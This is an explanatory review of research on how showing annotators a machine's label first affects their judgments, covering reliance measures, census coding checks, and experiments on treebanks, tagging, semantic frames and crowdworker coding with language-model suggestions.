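# How Seeing a Machine's Label First Changes Human Judgments of Text

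## What it means to show the machine's label first

Label-first presentation means showing a person a machine's label for a text before the person has recorded a judgment. For example, a program may have tagged the nouns and verbs in a sentence, marked a post as hateful or rated a news claim false. Labels that a machine adds for people to check and correct are called pre-annotation. Linguists, content platforms and fact-checkers all work this way, mainly because it saves time. However, studies going back to the 1960s suggest that people give different answers when they see one before forming their own.

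Two reviewers are checking a post left under a football match report that reads, "Send them all back where they came from." The first sees it with the machine's label, "hateful", and two buttons, accept and change. The second sees it with an empty field and has to work out who "them" refers to before filling it in, perhaps the visiting supporters or the foreign players in the home side. The first reviewer can do the same, but can also just decide whether "hateful" is acceptable. That reviewer will probably accept the label, and would probably have accepted "not hateful" if the machine had suggested that instead.

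Research teams choose between these two screens for practical reasons. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a paper on cheap text classification with large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), includes a small trial of both. Two people first corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the team removed the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer, so the team went back to showing labels for another 160 fragments. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators judged first and saw the model's output afterwards, because the team worried that the output would draw their judgments toward it.

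The agreement figures in the first trial do little to show how the machine's labels affected people's accuracy. Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who label the same texts choose the same label, often corrected for chance, and two people who rely on the same machine label will agree with each other whether or not that label is right. Measuring the effect on accuracy requires a gold standard, which is the set of labels that a study treats as correct when it scores people or machines. It also requires an unaided control, which is a group or an earlier session in which people judge the same texts without the machine's label.

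### Four outcomes and two rates

The reviewer is the person who accepts, changes or rejects the machine's label. Other terms for the reviewer in studies are annotator, rater, coder and moderator. Once there is a gold standard, every review of a machine label has one of four outcomes.

| | Machine's label is right | Machine's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Right label kept | Undercorrection |
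| Reviewer rejects it | Overcorrection | Wrong label caught |

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, turn the two failures into rates:

undercorrection = wrong labels accepted ÷ all wrong labels shown

overcorrection = right labels rejected ÷ all right labels shown

Undercorrection is a share of the machine's wrong labels, not of all its labels. If a machine mislabels 5 texts in 100 and the reviewer accepts 4 of those labels, undercorrection is 80 percent, even though 96 of the 100 final labels may well be right. Undercorrection also has to be reported together with overcorrection, because a reviewer who accepts every label scores 100 percent on undercorrection and zero on overcorrection, and one who rejects every label scores the reverse. A change to the screen that lowers undercorrection may therefore have made reviewers more alert, or it may only have made them more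 willing to reject any label.

When there are only two categories, rejecting a wrong label leaves the right one, but with fifty occupations or a few dozen parts of speech, the reviewer can replace one wrong label with another. Neither rate measures how often this happens.

### Why an accepted wrong label does not prove influence

If reviewers accept 40 percent of the wrong labels they see, that figure may overstate the machine's influence, because texts that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. A reviewer who accepts the label "hateful" on a harmless joke might have mistaken the joke for hate speech without seeing the label. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who receive advice from AI systems and finds that ten still score reliance only by whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. This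 method cannot distinguish mistakes caused by the advice from mistakes people would have made without it.

People can make many of the same mistakes as a model without seeing its labels. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to check the accuracy of sentences that Google's Gemini models had written, and built a separate fact-checking model to rate the same sentences. Among the 280 sentences where the fact-checking model was least confident, people who saw none of its output misjudged 38.5 percent of those it got wrong and 28.7 percent of those it got right. Reviewers who saw its labels but ignored them would therefore have shown an undercorrection rate of about 38 percent.

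For this reason Jain and colleagues count overreliance only as a difference from people working alone. Overreliance means doing worse with the machine's help than unaided on the texts the machine gets wrong:

overreliance = error rate with labels − error rate unaided, both on wrongly labeled texts

A separate control group gives this difference only as an average, so it cannot show which judgments the label changed. To find out, researchers must also record each person's judgment before showing them the label. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible sequences, in which the first judgment, the advice and the final decision are each right or wrong. Someone who starts out wrong, sees a wrong label and stays wrong counts as over-reliant under the older scoring. A newer scoring, which they trace to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, leaves that person out because the label changed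 nothing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also limits its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person and the system disagreed at first. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the machine's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own, which leaves reliance undefined when the two agree.

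However, a reviewer who has judged the post "not hateful" before seeing the label is in a different position from one who sees the post and the label together. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people judge first and four showed the advice from the start (some did both), so much of the research on reliance does not test label-first presentation. Holding the unaided session weeks earlier avoids this problem but adds noise, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes census staff who classified the same records twice, three weeks apart, and notes that one person's two sets of answers can differ on more than 10 percent of records. Without a comparison group, researchers would attribute all such differences to the label.

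### Dependent verification

Lyberg studied how people check other people's work. On census forms, respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and a coder assigns each description a number from a list of occupations or industries. A second person, the verifier, checks the number. Statisticians call this dependent verification if the verifier can see the first coder's number, and independent verification if not. Label-first review is dependent verification in which a machine replaces the first coder.

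Statistics Sweden, the national statistical office, had a rule of thumb that half of all wrong codes remained after a dependent check. A 1967 study of the 1965 census shows where such a figure comes from. Verification cut the errors in coding a person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy task, from 19 to 9 in one sample of about 1,150 records, a 53 percent reduction. It cut the errors in coding industry, a harder task with a three-digit code, from 80 to 53 in about 550 records, a 34 percent reduction. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, later reported from their own experiments that verifiers miss at least half of coding errors.

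None of this isolates the effect of seeing the first code. The census study counted as correct the majority answer of three skilled coders working independently, but all three agreed on the industry code for only 86 percent of the records. Some of the "errors" that verifiers left in place were defensible codes they might have chosen without seeing the first one, and Lyberg concedes that the method probably exaggerates how badly dependent checking performs. The office still moved most of its work to independent verification, which costs more and takes longer.

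### Why a label might change a judgment

Lyberg and colleagues turned to social psychology to explain the missed errors. Beck and colleagues apply four principles from that framework to machine labels: people try to spare mental effort, they decide by rules of thumb, their liking for a source can override their reasoning, and they expect a system to behave logically, not randomly.

The simplest prediction comes from assuming that people save effort. If rejecting a label takes more work than accepting it, for example because the reviewer must then type in the correct value, people will reject fewer labels, both correct and incorrect. Undercorrection should therefore rise and overcorrection should fall. The remedy is to make accepting a label take work too. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) applied a version of this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, where students reviewing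 grammatical labels had to delete a "#" sign from each line to approve its labels.

Beck and colleagues use first impressions as the rule of thumb. They predict that a reviewer who first sees three wrong labels will distrust later ones, while a reviewer who first sees three correct labels will become less wary. Trust in the source depends more on the reviewer than on the text, which implies that an AI enthusiast and a sceptic will respond differently to the same label on the same post, and that a distrustful reviewer will overcorrect. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) offers some support from a task other than labeling. When people wrote plans with an AI system's help, those with more confidence in the system tended to stay closer to its advice and those with more confidence in themselves tended to stray further from it, though both correlations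 were small. Beck and colleagues tested their predictions about effort, first impressions and trust in an experiment. They drew none from the fourth principle because they could not observe whether a reviewer expects the machine's mistakes to form a pattern.

Much of this literature uses the term automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The term describes the behavior but does little to explain it, because laziness and misplaced trust would each produce it.

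Anchoring is a more specific idea. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) used the word for estimates that stay too close to whatever value a person started from. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in groups that got 10 and 45 in groups that got 65, even though everyone could see that the number was arbitrary. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Applied to labels, anchoring predicts that even a label the reviewer knows to be worthless will influence their judgment, and that bonuses for accuracy will help little, whereas bonuses should help if reviewers follow labels only to save effort.

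Anchoring applies only loosely to text labels. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* links adjustment from an anchor to numerical prediction, where a person can move part of the way from the starting value and stop too soon. This can happen with a toxicity score from 0 to 100, but not with "noun" and "verb", which have no values between them. When Berzak and colleagues describe anchoring in grammatical labels, they use the term more broadly to mean that judgments drift toward existing values. For yes-or-no labels, this drift should appear mainly on borderline texts, where a small influence is enough to change the answer.

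Attention offers another explanation, which requires no change of opinion. In many tasks the machine highlights stretches of text, such as names, insults or factual claims, and the reviewer looks from one highlight to the next. Reviewers will look again at a false highlight, but nothing on the screen draws their attention to an insult the machine missed, so omissions should survive review more often than false alarms. In another kind of survey work, Lyberg and colleagues report that field staff who checked an existing list of housing units added only 81 percent of the units missing from it. The 19 percent they missed is a smaller share than the share of wrong codes that verifiers miss, but walking down a street and reading a form are too different for the comparison to count against the idea. People working alone overlook things too. The model in *WhoSaidIt* caught remarks that its annotators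 had missed, including the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", a clue that the speaker is a vegetarian.

Reviewers may be right to let the label influence them, although all of these explanations treat its influence as a fault. Unlike a wheel-of-fortune number in a question about Africa, a label from a machine that is usually right carries a good deal of information, and a reviewer who ignored it would make more mistakes. If reviewers treat the label as evidence, they should follow it most when they are unsure and the machine has a good record, and they should ignore a worthless label. Guo and colleagues supply a benchmark for this, an idealized decision-maker who knows how often each party is right and chooses between them accordingly. Compared with such ideals, people do not always rely on machines too much. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made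 yes-or-no judgments with an accurate automated aid that also gave its certainty, but they benefited from it far less than they would have if they had combined the information efficiently.

### An example with 1,000 texts

Showing reviewers a machine's labels can reduce their errors overall but increase them on the posts the machine gets wrong. In an invented example, a machine sorts 1,000 posts into "hateful" and "not hateful" and gets 900 right. Without the labels, reviewers misjudge 15 percent of the posts, both those the machine gets right and those it gets wrong. With the labels, they reject 5 percent of the right ones and accept 45 percent of the wrong ones, a little better than the Swedish rule of thumb. Their total errors fall from 150 to 90, but their errors on the 100 posts the machine got wrong rise from 15 to 45.

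| | Posts | Errors unaided | Errors with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 900 | 135 | 45 |
| Machine wrong | 100 | 15 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 90 |

When reviewers see the machine's label first, their total errors fall from 150 to 90, fewer than the 100 the machine would have made by itself. But the errors they share with the machine rise from 15 to 45, or from a tenth of all their errors to half. Undercorrection is 45 percent because the reviewers leave 45 of the machine's 100 mistakes uncorrected. They would have made 15 of those mistakes without seeing the label, so overreliance is 30 percentage points.

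Shared errors matter most to projects that collect several judgments on each post and keep the majority, because voting removes scattered errors much faster than errors that everyone picks up from the same label. If reviewers err independently of one another at the rates above, a majority of three gets about 61 posts wrong unaided and 49 with labels, so labels lose most of their advantage. With five reviewers, the majority makes more errors with labels (42) than unaided (27).

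The example also gives a standard for sensible use of the label. A reviewer working without the labels would disagree with the machine on 220 posts. The machine would be right on 135 of them and the reviewer on 85. A reviewer who can't tell which of these posts the machine labeled correctly should therefore side with it every time. That policy has an undercorrection rate of 100 percent but produces only 100 errors, compared with 150 for ignoring the labels. The reviewers in the table do better than either policy because they catch more than half of the machine's mistakes while rejecting few of its correct labels.

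How good must the machine be for the labels to help? Let *a* be the share of texts it labels correctly, and keep the reviewers' habits as they are. Their error rate with labels is

0.05*a* + 0.45(1 − *a*) = 0.45 − 0.40*a*

and unaided it is 0.15. The two are equal when 0.40*a* = 0.30, that is, at *a* = 0.75. Above 75 percent accuracy the labels reduce errors. Below it they add some: a machine that is right 60 percent of the time would leave these reviewers with 210 errors in 1,000 texts, 60 more than if they had never seen a label.

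The break-even accuracy depends on how much human and machine mistakes overlap. The example assumes that the posts the machine gets wrong are no harder for people than other posts, but the sentences that Jain and colleagues studied suggest that they are harder. If unaided reviewers erred on 30 percent of the posts the machine gets wrong and 13.3 percent of the rest, they would still make 150 errors in total, but overreliance would halve to 15 points and the break-even accuracy would drop to about 64 percent.

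Accuracy should also be measured on the labels reviewers see. The fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues built was right on 87.7 percent of all 1,918 sentences in their test set, but on only 60.5 percent of the 280 where its confidence was low. If a project lets the machine decide the easy texts and sends people the doubtful ones, the labels they see can fall below the threshold even when the machine's overall accuracy is well above it. Telling reviewers which labels are doubtful might help if the stated confidence (the certainty shown with a label, as a number or in words) is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the label is right.

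The 75 percent figure depends most on the assumption that reviewers' habits stay fixed. Reviewers who treated labels purely as evidence would follow them less as the machine became less accurate, and would never do worse than they do alone. Research on automated warning and diagnostic aids suggests that people adjust only partly. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…*, which draws on work from 2003 and 2007, people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but below about 75 percent reliability they may keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it. This threshold matches the break-even point here only by coincidence, since the numbers in this example are invented.

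## Trained annotators correcting machine-made tags and parse trees

For decades, linguists have had people correct grammatical labels produced by programs. Experiments on this work are a demanding test of whether seeing a machine's label changes people's judgments, because the annotators know some linguistics and follow written guidelines that settle most cases.

Part-of-speech tagging gives each word a category. In the sentence "You need help," "you" is a pronoun, "need" a verb and "help" a noun. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between them. "You" depends on "need" as its subject, and "help" depends on it as its object. Berzak and colleagues give an example in which the reviewer sees "help" labeled as a verb, as it would be in "they help me", and changes the tag to a noun and the relation to match. A tagger's accuracy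 is the share of words it tags correctly. The usual strict score for a parser, the labeled attachment score, is the share of words for which both the head and the relation are correct.

### The Penn Treebank comparison

The Penn Treebank is a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English with grammatical labels. At the start of the project, the team used an experiment to choose between tagging text by hand and correcting the output of PARTS, a tagger from AT&T Bell Labs. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) reports the experiment. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each worked through eight samples of 2,000 words, first tagging four from scratch and then correcting the machine's tags in the other four.

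| | From scratch | Correcting PARTS |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Errors against the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The paper reports that tagging from scratch took twice as long as correcting machine-made tags, with twice the disagreement and an error rate about 50 percent higher. The 50 percent figure is rough. The averages in the table show a difference of 35 percent, but one text contained many instances of a placeholder symbol for formulas, which the guidelines did not cover. Without that text, the error rate in the corrected samples falls to 3.4 percent and the difference grows to almost 60 percent.

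The project chose correction, and treebanks for German, French, Arabic and other languages followed its example. However, the experiment's design favored correction. Every annotator tagged first and corrected afterwards, so they had more practice by the time they corrected. They had also trained for fifteen hours on correcting and only six on tagging. The benchmark and the tagger, PARTS, were also both based on the Brown Corpus, an older collection. The team made the benchmark by converting the corpus's existing tags and correcting them by hand, and PARTS was trained on the same corpus. If the hand-correction missed a Brown Corpus tagging pattern, annotators who accepted it from PARTS would have been scored as right, while those who tagged from scratch and chose something else would have been scored as wrong.

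The figures also set an upper limit on undercorrection. The raw output of PARTS differed from the benchmark on 9.6 percent of words, and the corrected versions differed on 4.0 percent. Even if every remaining error was a wrong tag that the reviewer had accepted, the reviewer missed at most 42 percent of the wrong tags. Many of the wrong tags only reflected different conventions in the two tag sets, and these are probably easier to spot than real grammatical mistakes.

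### Weak and strong taggers

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, examined whether a worse tagger would still have helped. They trained eight versions of a tagger called MElt, each on between 10 and almost 38,000 sentences of the Penn Treebank. The versions' accuracy ranged from 66.5 to 96.4 percent. Two annotators corrected the output in a plain text editor. Both spoke fluent English as a foreign language and knew some linguistics, and one had tagged text before.

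One annotator needed about 7.5 minutes to label ten sentences unaided, and the other needed about 11.5. Both needed about 2.5 minutes when correcting the best tagger's labels. Practice does not explain the saving, since the unaided session came after the timed correction work. Only the worst version of the tagger slowed the annotators significantly, and labels that were 81.6 percent accurate saved about as much time as labels that were 96.4 percent accurate. Fort and Sagot suggest that reading a sentence takes the same time however accurate the labels are, while correction time is proportional to the number of errors, so below some error rate reading takes up most of the time. The 81.6 percent tagger was trained on only 50 sentences, which a project in a language without any tagger could label by hand.

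Accuracy was less simple. To measure it, both annotators tagged 50 sentences without machine labels and later went through the same sentences with labels, half from the best tagger and half from the one that was 81.6 percent accurate.

| | Unaided | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator, best tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| More accurate annotator, weak tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator, best tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
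| Less accurate annotator, weak tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both taggers, and more with the good one. The more accurate annotator did not improve with the good tagger and lost 2.3 points of accuracy with the weak one, or about a dozen words out of 523. Fort and Sagot attribute this loss to a lapse in concentration because the mistakes were so obvious. But the labels may have caused the lapse, since both annotators said they had concentrated harder without them.

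The more accurate annotator corrected most of the weak tagger's mistakes. At its usual accuracy, that tagger would have mislabeled about 96 of the 523 words, and the annotator's final version had about 22 errors, so undercorrection was at most about 23 percent. The best tagger would have made only about 18 mistakes in its 512 words, and the same annotator finished with about nine errors, so undercorrection could have been as high as half. A good tagger's few mistakes are more likely to be plausible than a poor tagger's, many of which anyone would notice.

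The labels also changed the kind of error people made. When the more accurate annotator worked unaided, the errors were scattered, and no particular confusion between tags occurred more than three times in 1,035 words. With the best tagger's labels, four of that annotator's roughly nine errors put an adjective tag on a past participle, a word like "broken" in "a broken window". The tagger, MElt, made this mistake systematically. Its best labels also raised chance-corrected agreement between the two annotators from 0.947 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, while the weak tagger's labels left agreement unchanged. One would expect fewer, more similar errors if both people were relying on the same tagger.

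Yet participles are hard for people too. The less accurate annotator tagged them as adjectives nine times in the unaided session, so a person who accepted this label from MElt might well have chosen it anyway. The benchmark is also imperfect. Fort and Sagot scored everyone against the Penn Treebank, whose annotators had corrected a tagger's output, and found that the more accurate annotator's unaided version of the second half was better than the Treebank itself.

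### Three gold standards for the same sentences

A gold standard made by annotators who saw a machine's labels first cannot cleanly show how those labels distorted it. In 2016 Berzak and colleagues got around this by making three gold standards for the same text and comparing them. The text was 360 sentences (6,979 words) from essays by upper-intermediate learners of English. The annotators were five students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had all studied linguistics. They had trained for two months, then spent five more months annotating learner English, in which each labeled about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many.

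For every sentence, the team randomly assigned the five students to five jobs. One labeled the sentence from scratch, and another reviewed that version. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo tagger and parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the Stanford tagger and the RBG parser. The fifth later acted as judge. The reviews produced a human-based standard, a Turbo-based standard and an RBG-based standard. The team did not tell the reviewers whether the labels came from a person or a program, so neither trust in machines nor distrust of them is likely to explain the results.

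The team then scored both parsers against each standard. These are the labeled attachment scores:

| Gold standard | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo-based | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG-based | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The Turbo and RBG parsers tie when scored against the human-based standard. Turbo wins by more than four points against a standard that a reviewer made by correcting Turbo's output, and RBG wins by three and a half against the RBG-based standard. A researcher who had only one of the parser-based standards would have concluded that the parser used to draft it was clearly better. The pattern is the same for tags, with smaller gaps.

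Each parser also scores higher on its rival's standard than on the human-based one. Reviewers keeping that parser's own labels cannot explain this gain. The two parsers share some tendencies, so a reviewer who leaves one parser's tendencies uncorrected also raises the other's score. Averaged over the two parsers, scores are about 6.3 points higher on a parser's own standard than on the human-based one, with 3.9 points specific to the parser and 2.5 shared. Switching to a program's own standard removes, on average, more than a third of a parser's apparent errors and about half of a tagger's.

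If the human-based standard is right, those proportions give a minimum for the share of errors that reviewers left uncorrected. By that standard, Turbo mislabeled 17.7 percent of the words. Its reviewers changed the head or relation on only 10.8 percent, so they must have left at least 39 percent of its wrong labels unchanged. The minimum for RBG is 32 percent. For the tags of either program it is 49 percent, close to the Swedish rule of thumb for occupation codes.

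The proviso matters because trained people do not agree on every parse. In a separate experiment without machine labels, Berzak and colleagues found that two students annotating 300 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* chose the same head and relation for 88.3 percent of words. After an independent review of each version, agreement rose to 90.3 percent. Two reviewed human standards would therefore have differed on about a tenth of the words, so some of the surviving "errors" must be defensible, as with the Swedish industry codes.

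### What the judges preferred

The judges ranked the competing versions wherever the standards disagreed, without knowing where each version came from. This tested whether the surviving labels were worse or only different. The judges preferred the human-based standard to the Turbo-based one for 64 percent of the disputed tags and heads and about 62 percent of the disputed relations. Their preference for the human-based standard over the RBG-based one was weaker, from 57 to 61 percent, and was not statistically significant for tags.

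These percentages cover only the disputed words. The human-based and Turbo-based standards differed on the heads of 444 out of almost 7,000 words. If the judges were right each time, correcting Turbo's parses instead of starting from scratch lowered accuracy on heads by about 1.8 points, and correcting RBG's lowered it by about 1.4. Both losses are much smaller than the inflation in the parsers' scores.

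Most of the effect came from labels that only one parser had produced. Berzak and colleagues took the cases where a reviewer had approved a parser's label that differed from the human-based standard, and split them by whether the other parser had given the same label. The table shows how often the judge preferred the human-based label.

| Source of the approved label | Tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
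| Turbo only | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| RBG only | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Both parsers | 52% | 58% | 52% |

When only one parser had produced a label, the reviewer who approved it had usually missed a mistake. The judges had almost no preference when both parsers had produced the label. The paper concludes that labels on which several parsers agree are good enough to keep. It proposes that people review those labels and label everything else from scratch, but does not test this. The conclusion is slightly too strong for heads, where the judges preferred the human-based version in 58 percent of 424 cases, a statistically significant result. Both parsers were also trained on the same treebank, so they may sometimes agree because they make the same mistake.

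The experiment doesn't show why the reviewers approved so many doubtful labels. They had to delete a "#" sign on each line to approve it, so they couldn't approve a word by scrolling past it. But deleting the sign was still quicker than typing a new tag, head or relation, and working out a parse takes far more effort than either. The reviewers may have been saving effort, or seeing the machine's label may have shifted their judgment toward it.

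### Czech reviewers who lost nothing

A later experiment with a similar task reached a more favorable conclusion. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) tested whether they could safely use machine-drafted trees for two million words of Czech they were about to parse. They used the parser UDPipe 2 with RobeCzech, a Czech language model. Four annotators worked on eight 1,250-word texts from a Czech translation of the *Wall Street Journal*. For each text, two annotators corrected the parser's trees and the other two built trees from scratch. The pairs swapped roles from text to text, and nobody saw the same text twice.

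With no other aids, the reviewers who corrected the parser's trees scored 95.0 on the strict measure and the annotators who started from scratch scored 94.5, a difference within the margin of error. Both scored 96.5 on heads alone. Starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average, but the annotators' speeds varied widely, and for two of them the parser's trees saved no time on one pair of texts each. Mikulová and colleagues estimated that parsing, together with the other aids they tested, would cut one pass through the two million words from about 5,400 hours to 3,400.

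Agreement also rose. Among annotators who had chosen the same head, chance-corrected agreement on the relation was 0.99 with the parser's trees and 0.96 without them. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the increase to the parser's influence on the annotators. Since accuracy hardly changed, the annotators seem to have made about as many mistakes with the trees as without them, but more often the same ones.

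### Why the two parsing studies differ

The obvious explanation is that the Czech parser was better. It scored about 91 on two earlier tests, and somewhat lower on these texts because some labeling rules had changed. The English parsers scored 82 on the learner essays. An experiment on classical Syriac also suggests that the quality of the tool matters. *First Results in a Study Evaluating Pre-annotation and Correction Propagation* (Felt, Ringger and colleagues, 2012) found that machine labels for the forms of words made annotators more accurate once the labels were at least 60 percent accurate, and faster once they were about 80 percent accurate.

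But by that measure, the English parsers were good enough to help. The taggers in the same experiment scored even higher, at over 95 percent, yet the judges still preferred human-based tags to the Turbo-based ones. Learners' grammatical mistakes don't explain the results either, because the findings held when the team repeated the analysis on corrected versions of the sentences.

Guidelines could account for part of the difference, because a label on the screen has less influence on a reviewer when the rules leave little room for choice. The Czech annotators who worked from scratch agreed on head and relation for roughly 92 percent of words, compared with 88 percent for the MIT students on English newspaper text. But the languages and label sets differ too much for this four-point gap to be strong evidence, and neither team varied its guidelines.

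The Czech project also had automatic checks, which warned annotators when a tree broke a rule, for example when a word that depended on a noun carried the label for an adverbial. These checks do not explain why the parser did no harm. Mikulová and colleagues tested every combination of aids, and reviewers matched the annotators working from scratch even when neither group had any checks. Checks alone made no significant difference. Combined with a second display, which showed an existing analysis of the sentence's meaning, they raised the strict score to 96.6 for reviewers and 96.8 for people starting from scratch, so they may still be worth having.

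What each team compared seems to matter more. The Prague team compared one person correcting a parser's output with one person starting from scratch. At MIT, two people had worked on the human-based standard and only one on each parser-based standard. The second person, a reviewer, changed 2.8 percent of the heads in a fellow student's version. If about four in five of those changes were improvements, an unreviewed version made from scratch would have had heads no better than the Turbo-based standard. Nobody ran that comparison, but the two studies seem compatible, because correcting a decent parser can be as accurate as one person's unaided work and still be less accurate than the unaided work of two.

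The two studies also used different references. At MIT, a judge ranked the finished standards without knowing their origin. In Prague, the people who had written the guidelines carefully compared all four versions of each text and settled the disagreements, but two of those versions came from reviewers who had started from the parser's tree. If both reviewers kept a doubtful label and the two people working from scratch each chose something different, the parser's choice would have looked like the most popular one. A mistake in all four versions would never have been discussed. Both effects would raise the reviewers' scores, though probably not by much, since the people working from scratch agreed with each other so often.

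These findings do not show that the corrected trees are suitable for testing parsers. Mikulová and colleagues did not measure whether their parser scored higher on trees that reviewers had corrected than on trees made from scratch. At MIT, that increase in parser scores was several times larger than the loss of annotation quality. A treebank can be accurate enough for training a program or studying Czech syntax and still unfairly favor the parser that drafted it. The same problem arises when researchers score language models on labels the models helped to produce.

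### Choosing the meaning of a verb

In *Assessing the benefits of partial automatic pre-labeling for frame-semantic annotation*, Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder (2009) tested labels for meaning rather than grammar. A semantic frame is a type of event or state, such as a collaboration, together with the roles that people and things play in it. Six annotators, including the three researchers, had to choose the right frame for verbs such as "feel", "look" and "rush", each of which has two to six possible frames. They worked through 360 sentences in three batches: one without labels, one with labels from a program called Shalmaneser, and one with much better labels that the team made by inserting errors into a gold standard.

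The labels did not save a significant amount of time. Picking a frame from a menu is quick, and a suggestion does not reduce the thought needed to work out which frame fits. The better labels did improve quality. On a measure that combines wrong choices with omissions, annotators averaged about 87 unaided, 89 with Shalmaneser's labels (not a statistically significant gain) and 92 with the better ones.

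Shalmaneser scored only about 67, so annotators were clearly not accepting all its labels. They had trouble with the same frames in all three conditions, and these differed from the frames Shalmaneser labeled poorly. Rehbein and colleagues conclude that even poor labels do not corrupt human judgment "on a grand scale". The results with the better labels can be read less favorably, because those labels scored about 91 before review. A reviewer who accepted every one would have beaten the average unaided annotator and come within about a point of the reviewers' actual score.

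Two annotators did worse with Shalmaneser's labels than with no labels, and both had worked on the batch with the better labels immediately before. Rehbein and colleagues attribute this to practice, because these two worked without labels last. Beck and colleagues' idea about first impressions also predicts this result, since it holds that people who start with good labels stop checking so closely. Two annotators are too few to tell which explanation is right.

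### Names the machine left unmarked

Tagging and parsing give every word a label, but a program that looks for gene or drug names marks only some words. Reviewers who focus on the marked words are therefore likely to overlook names the program missed.

Fort, Ehrmann and Nazarenko (2009), in *Vers une méthodologie d'annotation des entités nommées en corpus ?*, describe a microbiology project in which two experts revised 499 abstracts, about 110,000 words, after a dictionary lookup had marked the names of genes and proteins. The experts concentrated on correcting those marks at the expense of looking for new names. This is an observation from one project, and the paper gives no count of missed names and no comparison with unaided annotation. It recommends that other projects create this comparison by labeling a sample by hand, running the program on the same sample and comparing the results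 before starting on the rest.

Teams that looked for harm have mostly not found it. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2012) tested for bias in *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* and reported that machine labels saved time without lowering agreement or the annotators' performance. *Assisted annotation of biomedical text using rapTAT, an online learning-based tool* describes a program that learned from each batch of corrections and cut the workload by about half, with higher agreement among the assisted reviewers and no apparent loss of quality. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (2021), which covers names and other identifying details in pathology reports, also found that machine labels sped up the work and made little difference to quality, but warned that another tool might do harm.

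Reviewers can add many annotations that the machine missed. In *PGxCorpus, a manually annotated corpus for pharmacogenomics*, the machine had marked only 64 percent of the items in the final version, even counting marks with the wrong boundaries or type, so people had found more than a third on their own. But without a control group that annotated unmarked text, we can't know how many more they would have found without the machine's marks. The higher agreement among rapTAT's reviewers does not show this either.

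Some projects have changed the tool so that reviewers have less searching to do. In 2007, Ganchev's team trained a gene tagger to miss as little as possible, even if it made more false marks, and asked people only to reject the false ones, as Rehbein and colleagues describe. Fort and Sagot summarize another biomedical project, in which Alex and colleagues (2008) had one curator try a tool that missed less and a tool that made fewer false marks. The curator preferred the tool that missed less.

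## Randomized experiments on labels that depend on interpretation

At a group discussion in New York in 2022, one speaker praised a place called Phipps for its activities for children and the jobs people could get there. A language model suggested labeling the remark "Employers". Under the project's codebook, which defines each label, "Employers" applies when a speaker mentions a workplace as a factor in a health decision. The speaker mentioned jobs but no health decision. But the discussion was about how people got through the Covid-19 pandemic and whether they got vaccinated, so a careful reader could defend either accepting or rejecting the label.

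Undercorrection and overcorrection rates have no clear meaning for a remark like this, because its labels aren't definitely right or wrong. A suggestion may lead a reviewer to tick the "Employers" box when they would otherwise have left it empty, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. An experiment can measure this effect by comparing people who saw suggestions with people who didn't. Whether the effect is harmful depends on what the labels are for.

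### Suggestions for 200 conversation excerpts

The Phipps remark comes from an experiment in Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which used 200 excerpts from the New York discussions, each about 600 characters long. Community workers had written the codebook, which has 20 labels under seven themes, such as motives for vaccination and the role of community organizations. Crowdworkers could tick any number of labels for an excerpt, or none. Five people judged each excerpt in each condition, and nobody worked in more than one condition. A label counted if at least three of the five ticked it.

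One group worked unaided. Three others saw labels from a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The first saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw them as highlighted options in the form. The team repeated the plain-text condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. It also ran an unaided group and a plain-text group on 200 excerpts from similar discussions in Boston, with a longer codebook.

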